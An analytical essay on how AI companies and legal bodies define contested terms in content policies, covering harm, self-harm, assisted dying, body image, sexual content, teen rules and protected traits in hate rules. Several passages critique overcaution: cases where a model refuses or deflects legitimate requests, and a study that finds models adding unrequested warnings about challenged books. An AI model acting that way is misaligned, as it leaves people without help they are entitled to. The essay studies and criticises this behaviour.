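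A private company can lawfully restrict content for the attitude it expresses, although Indianapolis could not, because the First Amendment restrains only governments. A reader can still apply Easterbrook's comparison to any policy by keeping a scene equally explicit, changing the attitude it expresses and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, the company has taken a view on the attitude, and customers can ask it to defend that view.

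### Core, penumbra and two definitions of antisemitism

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why words leave room for such choices. He imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. An ordinary car falls within the word's core of settled meaning. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall within what Hart called its penumbra, where the word does not settle the matter and a judge has to decide what the rule should achieve. The boundary cases of a content policy likewise fall within the penumbra of its words.

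Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied in the same issue of the *Harvard Law Review* that judges need a rule's purpose even in its core cases. He imagined local patriots who wanted to put a Second World War military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck was clearly a vehicle, but it was unclear whether the rule should keep it out. His other example was a ban on sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who has nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger was asleep, but the ban was presumably aimed at people like the other man.

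Hart's defenders can answer that the truck is plainly a vehicle, and that whether a judge should make an exception is a separate question. The practical result for a content policy is much the same. A death threat is a core case of harassment, but a reviewer who looks only at the words will block a victim who pastes one into a chatbot to get help with a police report.

The dispute over how to define antisemitism shows how much can depend on a definition's borderline cases. In May 2016, the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted a "non-legally binding working definition" of antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews" (IHRA, 2016). Seven of its eleven examples concern Israel, including claiming that "the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavor" and comparing Israeli policy to that of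 the Nazis. IHRA adds that its examples "could" be antisemitic, depending on the overall context, and that criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country is not antisemitic.

New Politics' *Understanding Antisemitism Is About More Than Israel and Palestine* objects that the core sentence never specifies what the "certain perception" is. If so, anyone applying the definition has to rely on the examples. In 2021 a group of scholars published a rival, the Jerusalem Declaration, which defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews" and adds guidelines on speech about Israel and Palestine.

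The IHRA definition of antisemitism and the Jerusalem Declaration both cover Holocaust denial and the myth of a Jewish conspiracy to control the world. They differ on someone who calls Israel a racist project and wants to replace it with one state in which Jews and Palestinians have equal rights. That position comes close to the wording of an IHRA example, but the Jerusalem Declaration says that opposing Zionism or supporting a single state with full equality is not antisemitic on its face. It also says that hostility to Israel could express hatred of Jews, a reaction to a human rights violation, or a Palestinian's feelings about their own experience of the state.

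NGO Monitor's *The Jerusalem Declaration’s Bogus Definition of Anti-Semitism* defends the older IHRA definition as a remedy for "willful blindness" about the sources of hate crimes against Jews, and describes a "new" anti-Zionist antisemitism that recycles Soviet-era language and images. The American Jewish Committee, which helped draft the original wording, argues in *The Working Definition of Antisemitism* that a government shows it understands the threat by adopting the definition. Behind these arguments is a serious concern that people who hate Jews can learn to say "Zionists" instead, and that a definition requiring hostility to Jews "as Jews" may not cover them. Critics of the IHRA definition have an equally serious concern that officials will treat a political position as bigotry and that Palestinians will suffer most of the harm.

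Both sides leave a lot to context, which makes a single post hard to judge. The Jerusalem Declaration allows a reader to consider the speaker's intention, identity and pattern of speech over time, but moderation software often has none of this information.

Dozens of governments have adopted the IHRA definition of antisemitism. In December 2019 President Trump ordered American agencies to consider it when they enforce civil rights law, which covers universities that receive federal money. Kenneth Stern, who led the drafting of the original text for the American Jewish Committee, has protested against this use. He says he wrote it to help people collect data in different countries, not to regulate campus speech. Counting a doubtful remark as antisemitic makes a researcher's statistics slightly less accurate, but it may lead a university to discipline a student.

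### "Sex" in the Equality Act

Britain's Equality Act 2010 defines a woman as "a female of any age", but that left open whether the term includes trans women with a gender recognition certificate. The Gender Recognition Act 2004 created these certificates and provides that a holder's gender becomes the acquired one "for all purposes", subject to exceptions in other laws. In 2018 the Scottish Parliament passed a law that set a target for women to fill half of the non-executive seats on public boards. Scottish ministers later issued guidance that counted trans women with a certificate towards the target. The campaign group For Women Scotland argued that the guidance misread the Equality Act, but two Scottish courts sided with the ministers. On April 16, 2025, in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers*, five justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed them and held that "sex"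 in the Equality Act means biological sex.

The justices based their decision mainly on how the ministers' reading would affect the rest of the Act. The Act protects women from discrimination over pregnancy. If a certificate changed a person's sex under the Act, a pregnant trans man who held one would legally be a man and lose that protection. A lesbian association would have to admit trans women with certificates who were attracted to women. Because certificates are confidential, a service provider could not tell which trans women it had to treat as women. The justices stressed that they were not defining "woman" outside the Act. They also noted that the Act still protects trans people from discrimination because of gender reassignment, and from sex discrimination by someone who takes them for a woman or a man.

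For Women Scotland and its supporters welcomed a definition that let women's refuges and lesbian groups know whom they could lawfully exclude. Critics answered that the ruling removed much of the meaning of the words "for all purposes" in the 2004 Act, which Parliament had passed after the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had to give trans people legal recognition. Melanie Field, a former civil servant who worked on the Equality Act, said that its drafters had intended people with certificates to count as their acquired sex. Many trans people also objected that the court had refused to hear from two trans applicants, although it did hear from Amnesty International, which supported the ministers.

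The dispute was about both law and morals. The justices could fairly say that they were working out what Parliament had enacted, but three courts had read its words in two ways, and each reading benefited one group and disadvantaged another. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, issued interim guidance within ten days of the ruling. It then consulted on a new code of practice, received more than 50,000 responses and sent a draft to ministers in September 2025.

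### Who has the authority to define

In *Defining Reality* (2003), the American rhetoric scholar Edward Schiappa proposed that people in disputes like these ask how they ought to use the word, given what they want to do with it, instead of what the thing really is. He thought they should also ask who should have the power to decide and whose interests a definition serves.

One of his cases was the definition of "wetland". In his 1988 presidential campaign, George H. W. Bush had promised no net loss of American wetlands. In 1991 his administration proposed a definition that required land to stay wet for longer. It would have removed protection from tens of millions of acres, and developers could have drained them without Bush technically breaking his promise. Scientists protested, and the government never put the proposal into effect.

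The wetlands case suggests that a definition can depend on evidence as well as power. Scientists had evidence about which soils hold water and which land filters pollution or prevents floods, but they could not establish by measurement how much of that land the country should protect. Schiappa's question about authority applies to that remaining choice. In the United States, officials whom voters could remove made the choice, whereas at an AI company staff make it.

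### Decided cases for AI models

Courts add to a definition every time they apply it, and later judges consult the results. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that AI models need a similar body of decided cases. He starts from Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which one model grades another's answers against written principles. If a principle requires fairness, the model has to get the meaning of "fair" from its training text. Anthropic's researchers once tried the single principle of doing what is good for humanity. It worked better than one might expect, but they conceded that it left the interpretation to the AI. Caputo draws on Hart here, noting that people learn what "vehicle" covers largely from examples.

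He builds on a method that researchers at the University of Washington devised. They took questions from an online legal advice forum and asked legal experts which facts would change their view of a good answer. The experts named facts such as the user's location and whether children were involved. A language model then wrote variations on each question, changing one fact at a time, and members of the public judged possible responses.

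Caputo would combine this with written principles. People would choose a principle, a model would generate hard cases under it, and people would decide the cases and explain why. If people who started from different principles agreed on a case, it would become a fixed point for later ones. He takes this idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls such results "incompletely theorized agreements". For example, someone who cares about free expression and someone who wants to protect victims might agree that a chatbot should help the victim with her police report, without settling which value matters more.

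Caputo calls law and AI alignment "isomorphic", meaning that they share a structure, so what works in one may well work in the other. The evidence for this was thin when he drafted most of the essay in 2024. By his account, nobody had yet used the case method to train a language model. He also acknowledges a gap in the theory. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, so a model needs some idea of which similarities matter. A roast and a bullying message may share every word and differ only in whether the target asked for it. Someone still has to decide that consent matters, and a definition of harassment would have contained the same value judgement.

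Cases do make the judgement easier to see, because it is easier to object to the verdict on one joke than to the word "abusive". But courts get their cases from people who have lost something, while a company that writes its own may never think of the cases that would expose the flaws in its definition. Caputo's comparison of training data to precedent also has a weakness. A judge must follow precedent even when she disagrees with it, and a higher court can correct her if she misreads it. Training examples shape a model's answers without placing it under any such duty, and nobody can appeal on the ground that the model misread one.

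The analogy with law still supports a fairly modest proposal. A company could publish worked cases, with reasons, beside each rule, and experiments could test whether its models then followed the rule more predictably. The institutions would still differ. As Caputo notes, Congress can pass a law to overturn a court's reading of a statute, while AI companies write the policies for their own models.

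### What private policies lack

In public law, definitions come to light through published reasons, consultation, review by a court and amendment. Published reasons matter most, because the others depend on them. Bybee gave reasons for his definition, but for nearly two years hardly anyone outside the government could read them. Readers found the mistake about health benefits soon after the leak. AI companies publish some reasons. Anthropic explains many of its policy changes, and OpenAI has described how it writes its Model Spec. But they seldom say which rival definition they rejected, and they mostly keep private their guidelines for the people who label training examples.

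British law required the equality regulator to consult before issuing its code, whereas AI companies can choose whether to consult. Anthropic once invited about 1,000 people to propose and vote on principles for a model, and the resulting list of 75 overlapped with the company's own by roughly half. According to Caputo, a model using the public's list scored as well on performance tests as one using the company's list, and showed less bias. But press reports at the time said Claude still used the company's list.

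Private policies most clearly lack review by an independent court. A customer can sue for breach of contract, and judges sometimes read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. Consumer law can also void unfair terms. But the judge will generally ask what the policy means and whether the company kept to it, not whether "harassment" ought to cover the joke. A company can set up a substitute, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its advice on policy.

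Companies amend their definitions far more easily than legislatures do, and Anthropic's usage policy has gone through five versions in a little over three years. This makes it easier to fix a drafter's mistake, but it is less useful to a customer who thinks a definition is wrong when the company does not. People in Indianapolis could vote for a different council, and Parliament can still rewrite the Equality Act if voters want it to. The customer can complain or switch to another company's model, which may have much the same definition.

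## Harm: self-harm, sexual content and the user's own choices

The stated purpose of most AI content policies is to prevent harm. Anthropic wants to stop people from using its products to "create or contribute to real-world harm". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) lists harm minimization among five core values. Anthropic's policy never defines harm, although its clauses on suicide, body weight and sex all depend on some idea of it.

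DeCook, Cotter and Kanthawala (2021), in *Safe from "Harm"*, collected 270 public documents in which Twitter, Facebook and YouTube discussed harm, and found that none of the three companies clearly or consistently defined it either. The companies tended to treat harm as something physical that happens offline. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has a framework for counting AI harms, but it defines an AI harm as a case in which someone or something "experiences harm (or potential for harm)". CSET deliberately left the details open so that different databases could specify their own.

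### A jockey's diet

Suppose a jockey asks a chatbot for a severe diet to make the weight for a race. He is an adult, he knows that such diets weaken his bones, and he wants to ride anyway. If the chatbot refused, his trainer would give him much the same diet. Whether the chatbot harms him by helping depends on what counts as harm.

On the simplest account, you harm people when you set back their interests, meaning the things they have a stake in, such as health, money or reputation. If a chatbot gives a jockey a diet that damages his health, it harms him on this account, even if the diet also helps his career.

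Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, thought this account too broad to guide the criminal law. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he counted a setback as harm only if it wronged the person by violating their rights. A café owner who loses customers to a better café suffers a setback, but nobody wrongs her. Nor does anybody wrong a person who freely consents to a risk, so on Feinberg's account the chatbot does not harm the jockey.

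Other philosophers say the chatbot harms the jockey only if its help leaves him worse off than he would have been without it. By that test it doesn't harm him, because his trainer would have helped him instead. This has the awkward consequence that if two people are each ready to supply something dangerous, each can deny doing any harm by pointing to the other. Technology companies still sometimes reason this way. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec generally let a model translate or summarize sensitive text that a user had pasted in, because for someone who already has the text "the incremental risk for harm in transforming it is minimal".

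The two accounts on which the chatbot did not harm the jockey can lead to different conclusions if the story changes slightly. If the trainer would have refused to give him the diet, the chatbot's help leaves the jockey worse off, though he still consented to it. If the jockey can no longer stop dieting when the season ends, his consent is doubtful, but the help doesn't leave him worse off because his trainer would have given him the diet anyway.

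Harm also differs from offence, which is a passing unpleasant feeling such as disgust or embarrassment. Feinberg illustrated offence with a bus ride on which other passengers do a series of revolting things while you wait for your stop. A private conversation with a chatbot normally has no unwilling witness. Risk is the chance of harm, and most content rules deal with risk because no one has yet been harmed when the model replies.

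Some people also think that conduct can be wrong without harming, offending or endangering anybody. One rule in OpenAI's 2025 specification comes close to this view. If a user says he is building a bomb and asks for the volume of a sphere, the model should refuse, because helping "would be an implicit endorsement" of his plan. It would do the same calculation for anyone else. The calculation adds almost nothing to the danger, so OpenAI's reason has more to do with complicity than with harm.

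Many rules protect third parties. A rule is paternalistic if it restricts people for their own good, and moralistic if it restricts harmless conduct because it is considered wrong. John Stuart Mill opposed both paternalism and moralism in *On Liberty* (1859). Yet he thought a bystander could seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. Feinberg called this soft paternalism, because it overrides only choices that are uninformed or otherwise not really the person's own. Hard paternalism would stop the man even if he knew the bridge was unsafe.

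OpenAI's 2025 specification placed as many rules as possible at the lowest level of authority, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning from the October 2026 version that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". On his reading, the model should warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

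### Suicide, self-harm and assisted dying

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) forbade users to "encourage or engage in any form of self-harm". The current policy forbids them to "promote, facilitate, or glamorize suicide or self-harm". Its examples include soliciting methods, or instructions for carrying out these behaviours or hiding them from others.

The verbs and examples in Anthropic's self-harm clause do not quite match. Promoting suicide means recommending it, but a person who solicits a method may only be asking a question. That person could be a crime novelist who wants a plausible death, or a parent who wants to know what to lock away while a depressed son is at home. A reviewer who relied on the verbs would probably allow both questions, but one who relied on the examples might block them. The clause has no exemptions, although Anthropic's impersonation rule exempts clearly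 disclosed fiction. The self-harm clause's wording about hiding is also unclear, since it could apply to a woman who stopped hurting herself years ago and wants to cover her scars for a job interview.

OpenAI has used both narrow and broad wording on self-harm. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes its usage policies as prohibiting the "promotion" of suicide and self-harm. The 2025 Model Spec is broader and tells the model not to "encourage or enable" self-harm. This is a root-level rule, which no customer can override. In one example, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an everyday item that people can also use to hurt themselves. The model should respond to the possible danger and not answer the shopping question. OpenAI accepts that some people who ask will simply want the item and may find the reply insulting.

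These clauses mainly take a position on paternalism, and the best argument for them is a soft-paternalist one. Suicidal crises often pass, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, so a refusal may protect what the person will want next month. A model that sees only a few lines of text is unlikely to be able to tell a settled decision from a crisis. The ban on glamorizing suicide also protects other people who might read the result.

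Assisted dying is harder to fit into this argument. Oregon has let doctors prescribe lethal medication to terminally ill adults since 1997, and under its statute such a death is not suicide for any legal purpose. Opponents of these laws usually call the practice assisted suicide. Anthropic's policy does not mention assisted dying, although it does address how local law affects its definition of a minor.

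Suppose a woman with terminal cancer in Oregon asks Claude who qualifies for assisted dying, how to raise the subject with her doctor and what the last day is like. Her first two questions are about law and medical procedure. The third comes close to "soliciting methods" if her death would count as suicide, and the policy does not specify whether it would.

The best argument for silence is that Claude cannot check a diagnosis or a location. If the policy made an exception for terminal illness, people in crisis could learn to claim that they were terminally ill. But the woman's doctors can check both, and if Claude offers her only a crisis line, it treats a considered decision as a symptom. Anthropic could let Claude explain the law and what patients can expect, while leaving drugs and doses to the doctors. That information would do little to help a person in crisis harm themselves, and the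 policy would make the company's choice visible to both supporters and opponents of assisted dying.

### Weight, shape and "harmful idealization"

The current policy has clauses on eating disorders and body image, which the 2023 policy lacked. Anthropic forbids promoting or facilitating eating disorders, including by requesting "methods for restriction, purging, or compensatory exercise". The jockey asks for restriction methods but may not have an eating disorder, so he is a boundary case here too.

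The clause on body image forbids content that promotes "harmful idealization of body weight, shape, or type". The word "harmful" could mean that idealizing any body type is harmful, or that only some idealization is and the reviewer must decide which. Anthropic says the clause includes "shaming, ranking, or critiquing people's bodies based on their size or shape" and presenting weight or shape as a measure of a person's "inherent worth or discipline".

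The list is easier to apply than the word "harmful", but it also covers much that isn't cruel. Bodybuilding judges rank competitors by the shape of their bodies, and a competitor who uploads a photograph and asks what to improve wants the same kind of critique. He chose to be judged and is not shaming anyone.

Worth and discipline also raise different disputes. Hardly anyone would openly argue that thin people are worth more, but many people, including wrestling coaches, believe that keeping to a weight takes discipline. Others reply that weight depends heavily on genes, income and medication, and that praising lean people for their discipline insults everyone else. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but two people who agreed about how far people can control their weight could still disagree about whether praising that control is encouraging or cruel. Anthropic takes a side by putting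 discipline next to worth. The policy includes neither the alternative view nor a reason for rejecting it, so to someone who reads only the policy, this is a hidden value commitment.

Protecting third parties explains much of the clause. Eating disorders have some of the highest death rates of any mental illness, and vulnerable people may see content that its author meant as motivation. Thousands of posts can matter together even if no single one does measurable damage, which is the best argument for a broad wording. But the clause covers creating such content as well as sharing it. If a woman asks Claude for a private note telling her that reaching her target weight will prove her discipline, no third party will read it, so the reason for refusing has to be paternalistic.

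The body-image clause is probably too broad for its purpose. It could exempt sport, medical advice and criticism people ask for about their own bodies, because Anthropic's separate ban on shaming, humiliating or bullying individuals would still protect people from mockery.

### Sexual content for adults

In 2023 Anthropic banned "pornographic content or content meant for sexual gratification". The current policy drops the reference to gratification and bans sexually explicit content, including anything that would "depict or request sexual intercourse or sex acts", as well as erotic chats, incest, and material about fetishes or fantasies. It has no exception for art, medicine or education. Taken literally, the ban covers a sex-education leaflet and a good deal of published fiction. Anthropic would probably say it didn't mean to ban the leaflet, but the wording doesn't show whether it meant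 to ban a novelist's love scene.

OpenAI has changed its position several times:

- **May 2024:** OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* included the rule "Don't respond with NSFW (not safe for work) content".
- **February 2025:** The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes a revision that reserved the "prohibited" category for sexual content involving minors. Erotica became sensitive content, which the model could produce in appropriate contexts.
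- **October 2025:** The specification still told the model not to generate erotica, except in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". OpenAI added that it was exploring a "grown-up mode". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT the same month.
- **March 2026:** After two delays, OpenAI shelved the adult mode indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).
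- **September 2026:** Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the plan had no launch date and that ChatGPT's existing restrictions still applied.

The two companies' practices are therefore more similar than the announcements suggested. Neither offers erotica to adults as an ordinary feature, though OpenAI's 2025 wording, unlike Anthropic's current wording, could permit it for a novelist.

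The harm that Anthropic's general ban on sexual content is meant to prevent is difficult to identify. Other clauses already cover the clearest victims by forbidding sexual content about minors and intimate images of people who have not consented, so the general ban mainly affects content about consenting or fictional adults. If an adult asks for such a story in private, nobody else need see it, so offence gives little reason to refuse. A moral objection to erotica would be a reason, but Anthropic does not say that erotica is wrong. The company may prefer not to sell it, as a bookshop may prefer not to stock it. That would be a legitimate commercial choice, but Anthropic presents the policy as a way to prevent harm.

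OpenAI had a paternalistic concern: it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product, Android Authority reported. The product also raised a concern about third parties. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, OpenAI's age check mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, and ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, about 12 million of them could have passed as adults. OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

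These reasons are also the best case for Anthropic's wording. A complete ban needs no age check, and reviewers don't have to decide which love scenes are art. But it treats a romance writer in her fifties as though she were a child or at risk of becoming attached to the software. An exception for artistic and educational work, like OpenAI's, would help her without permitting erotic chats, where attachment seems most likely. Reviewers would then have to judge what is artistic, and some users would falsely claim that their erotic requests were for a novel.

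### A different answer at 17

People who reject paternalism towards adults usually accept it towards children, whose choices are less informed and less settled. Mill excluded children from his argument in *On Liberty*. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, citing their different developmental needs. OpenAI committed to putting safety first, treating teens like teens, encouraging offline relationships and trusted sources of help, and setting clear expectations. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

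The model should take extra care with teenagers over suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and body image, drugs and other dangers, explicit material, romantic or sexual roleplay, and requests to keep something unsafe secret. A 17-year-old apprentice jockey who asked for the severe diet would presumably get a safer alternative and a suggestion to see a doctor, even if he understood the risks as well as the adult does. The rule uses his age in place of a judgement about whether the choice is really his own.

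The effect of age varies by clause. OpenAI's 2025 ban on encouraging suicide already applied to everyone, so the principles mostly add encouragement to seek offline support. They make a bigger difference to sexual content, because OpenAI set its erotica rule at the "system" level, where it can vary rules by a user's age. On body image, OpenAI singled out teenagers for extra care, while Anthropic's clause applies to users of any age, so the bodybuilder would have good reason to prefer OpenAI's approach.

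Some adults still get the answers meant for teenagers. OpenAI said it would default to the under-18 experience whenever it was unsure of someone's age, and that adults could then verify theirs. OpenAI justified its rule for under-18s by the immaturity of teenagers, but the rule becomes hard paternalism when it applies to an adult who would rather not prove their age.

In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the guardrails were not working as promised.

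### Warnings about restricted books

A model can also warn people and then leave the choice to them, as Mill's bystander would have done if there had been time. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) measured how often models do this when people ask about controversial books. They took 200 books, such as *Gender Queer* and *Beloved*, that someone had formally asked an American school or library to remove or restrict. They matched these by period and genre with 200 books that had no such record, and asked six models 17 questions about each book. Some questions were neutral, while others were written as if from a teacher planning a lesson or a parent wondering whether to let a 14-year-old read the book.

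The researchers collected 40,800 answers in February 2026 and used software to search them for refusals, cautionary phrases and mentions of particular topics. People checked a tenth of the answers by hand and agreed with the software 94% of the time.

| Share of answers | Restricted books | Other books |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to discuss the book | 0.13% | 0.01% |
| Contained a warning | 44.6% | 33.3% |
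| Mentioned sexual content | 87.5% | 44.5% |
| Mentioned LGBTQ+ themes | 24.6% | 1.0% |
| Mentioned violence | 76.0% | 86.0% |

The models refused only 30 times in all. The gap in warnings ranged from 8.4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 15.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also depended heavily on the question. It was 13.5 points when a parent asked about a 14-year-old, but it disappeared when the user asked directly for the most explicit scenes, because the models then hedged about every book.

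Yu and colleagues conclude that companies have moved from refusals to warnings. Their data support this for discussions of books, but they describe no requests to write a sexual scene, so the result reveals little about the bans on erotica. The largest gap, 19 points, came from a question about why a book had been challenged or restricted. An accurate answer about a restricted book would often include a word such as "explicit", which the software counted as a warning.

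They also argue that the models exaggerate how sexual restricted books are. They estimate that about 65% of the restricted books and 5% of the others contain sexual content, a difference of 60 points. The difference in the models' answers was only 43 points. The models mentioned sex too often for both groups and, if anything, understated the difference between them.

It is harder to tell whose idea of harm the warnings reflect. A model may warn a parent about *Gender Queer* because of the book's content, or because the model's training text contains many complaints about it. A warning based on content helps the parent choose, but one based on complaints passes on other people's disapproval as though it were information. The study cannot distinguish between these causes because the researchers did not match the books by how much sexual content they contain. A better test would compare equally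 explicit books, only some of which had drawn complaints.

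## Hate: which groups are protected, and from what

Hateful speech is aimed at other people, whereas a jockey who asks for a severe diet mainly puts himself at risk. Whoever drafts a ban on hateful speech must decide which traits to protect, whether the list is exhaustive, and whether to protect men as fully as women. The drafter must also decide whether the speaker's intention matters and whether an insult to a religion counts as an insult to its followers.

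### Five definitions in use

Companies apply their definitions of hate in different places. Anthropic's usage policy binds its customers. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation classifier, whose scores they can use to enforce any rules they choose. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a set of Google classifiers of the same name that check text for six types of harm. Meta's classifier, Llama Guard 3, uses 14 hazard categories written by MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) quotes the category for hate. Meta has a separate and much longer policy, *Hateful conduct*, for posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

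| Definition | Traits | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste, disability | Promoting "hateful behavior"; engaging in or promoting discrimination |
| OpenAI | The same, with nationality instead of national origin | Content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" |
| Google (ShieldGemma) | "identity and/or protected attributes" | Targeting these, for example with racial slurs; dehumanizing, belittling or vilifying |
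| MLCommons | "sensitive, personal characteristics" | Content that demeans or dehumanizes people |
| Meta | Race, ethnicity, caste, national origin, religious affiliation, disability, serious disease, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation | "direct attacks against people" |

The lists look alike partly because drafters copy existing ones. The download page for Google's *shieldgemma-2b* classifier has a sample rule ending in "religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status, or caste". OpenAI's list ends with the same five traits in the same order. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Katerina Korre and colleagues, 2025) gathered 493 definitions of hate speech from more than 100 cultures and found that dictionaries, laws and online platforms often borrowed from one another without considering the culture the definition was for.

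Anthropic's policy never defines "hateful behavior", and its list of traits applies only to discrimination. A customer who wants a poem expressing loathing for vegans therefore cannot tell from the policy whether the poem counts as hateful. Three companies give a full list of protected traits, but only Meta's includes gender identity. The other two use "gender", which leaves unclear whether gender identity is covered. British courts had to settle a similar question about "sex" in the Equality Act.

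### The end of "any other identifying trait"

OpenAI's list of protected groups is closed. Hateful content about any other group counts as harassment, and OpenAI gives chess players as an example. The rule probably matters little for chess players, but it also applies to homeless people, and strangers do attack people for being homeless. A developer who blocks hate but allows harassment would let hateful content about homeless people through.

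Anthropic's list of protected attributes used to be open-ended. In June 2024, Anthropic banned promoting discrimination based on attributes "such as" race, ethnicity, religion, nationality, gender and sexual orientation, "or any other identifying trait". A later version replaced "nationality" with "national origin" but kept the final phrase, according to a copy held by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The version in force since November 12, 2026 drops that phrase, adds caste and disability, and introduces the list with "including".

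Anthropic's policy probably forbade discrimination by caste or disability even before its new list named them, since both are identifying traits, but naming them still matters to people. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill to name caste in the state's civil rights law. Some Hindu groups objected that it would single out South Asians, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying existing law already covered caste. Supporters had argued that managers who had never heard of caste discrimination would not recognize it in a more general category. Anthropic's new list helps with that problem because reviewers no longer have to work out whether the policy covers caste.

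Other requests may no longer be covered. Suppose a landlord asks Claude to write an advertisement that turns away tenants on state benefits. The 2024 wording arguably covered this request, because living on benefits could count as an identifying trait. The 2026 list does not mention benefits. The list follows the word "including", which usually introduces examples, so a reviewer could add to it, but she would first need to know what makes an attribute "protected". The law is the obvious place to look, but American states differ on whether landlords may refuse tenants because of their source of income.

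Citizenship may also have lost protection, in two steps. Anthropic first replaced "nationality" with "national origin", which concerns where a person or their family comes from. An employer who rejects everyone with a foreign passport discriminates by nationality but not necessarily by national origin, a distinction the US Supreme Court drew in 1973. The phrase "any other identifying trait" still covered the rejected applicants, but Anthropic has since removed that too. Age was never on the list. A job advertisement that excludes people over 50 will often break Anthropic's separate ban on illegal activity, but that depends on local law, which Anthropic refused to rely on when it defined a minor.

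The new wording is broader in one respect. The older versions only forbade users to "promote" discriminatory practices, while the current one also forbids users to "engage in" them. It therefore covers an employer who uses Claude to reject Dalit applicants, even if the employer never advocates doing so.

Anthropic has published little to explain any of this. In 2025, it gave reasons for its changes on elections and cybersecurity but none for "national origin". The list of main changes at the start of its October 2026 announcement does not mention protected attributes. There is a good case for dropping the phrase, since almost any way of telling people apart uses an identifying trait, and customers could not have known where the rule stopped. But whether to protect benefit claimants or former prisoners is a moral question. If the new list excludes them, it contains an unstated value judgement,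 which Anthropic could make explicit by saying whether the list is complete.

### Men, white people and other dominant groups

A list of protected traits covers dominant and marginalized groups alike, at least as written, since "race" includes white people and "gender" includes men. The strongest argument against this symmetry is based on why hate speech is harmful. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), Waldron argued that it attacks the assurance that vulnerable minorities can live as equal members of society. A man who reads that men are selfish may be annoyed, but he seldom has reason to doubt that he can get a job or walk home safely.

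Symmetry has practical advantages, though. The dominant group varies by country. Hindus are a majority in India and a small minority in Britain, so without symmetry, a company with customers in both would have to rank groups separately in each country and defend its rankings to the people it placed at the top.

Lists that protect all races and both sexes equally can also produce odd results. In 2017 Julia Angwin and Hannes Grassegger reported in ProPublica that Facebook had used slides to train reviewers to protect white men but not Black children. Facebook protected race and sex but not age, and a group lost its protection if any trait in its description was unprotected. Meta now protects age when a post mentions it together with a protected trait, so the policy covers Black children.

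At a policy meeting, Facebook (2018) considered whether to treat gender differently from other protected characteristics, and discussed the sentence "boys are gross". The current policy still lists sex as protected but allows people to curse at a gender after a romantic break-up. In December 2020 The Washington Post reported that the company had set its enforcement software to give lower priority to comments about white people, men and Americans, without changing its written rules.

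Meta's definitions of stereotypes and slurs also depend on history. Meta bans dehumanizing comparisons that people have "historically" used to attack or exclude a group, and describes slurs as words often tied to past discrimination. So although the list of protected traits treats groups symmetrically, these prohibitions mostly protect groups with a history of persecution. That may well be a sensible compromise, but the list alone doesn't show it.

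### Intention, effect and attacks on ideas

Researchers disagree about whether hate depends on the speaker's intent or the words' effect. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 372 studies of language models and harmful content and compares earlier definitions of the main terms. One definition from 2017 covers communication intended to demean, humiliate or insult a group. Google's Jigsaw unit defined toxic remarks as those that tend to drive people out of a conversation. The labels are also unsettled, and Zhang and colleagues put Meta's 2022 definition of identity-based attacks under online harassment.

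If a policy defines hate by intention, a historian can quote Nazi propaganda without breaking the rule, but software can rarely detect what someone intends. Defining hate by its effect protects the target of a careless remark, although the same remark may then count as hateful with one audience and harmless with another. Anthropic's 2023 policy considered effect, covering only hate speech or discriminatory practices "that could cause harm". By June 2024 the policy no longer included this condition. OpenAI's definition requires neither intention nor effect, because it is enough that content "expresses" hate.

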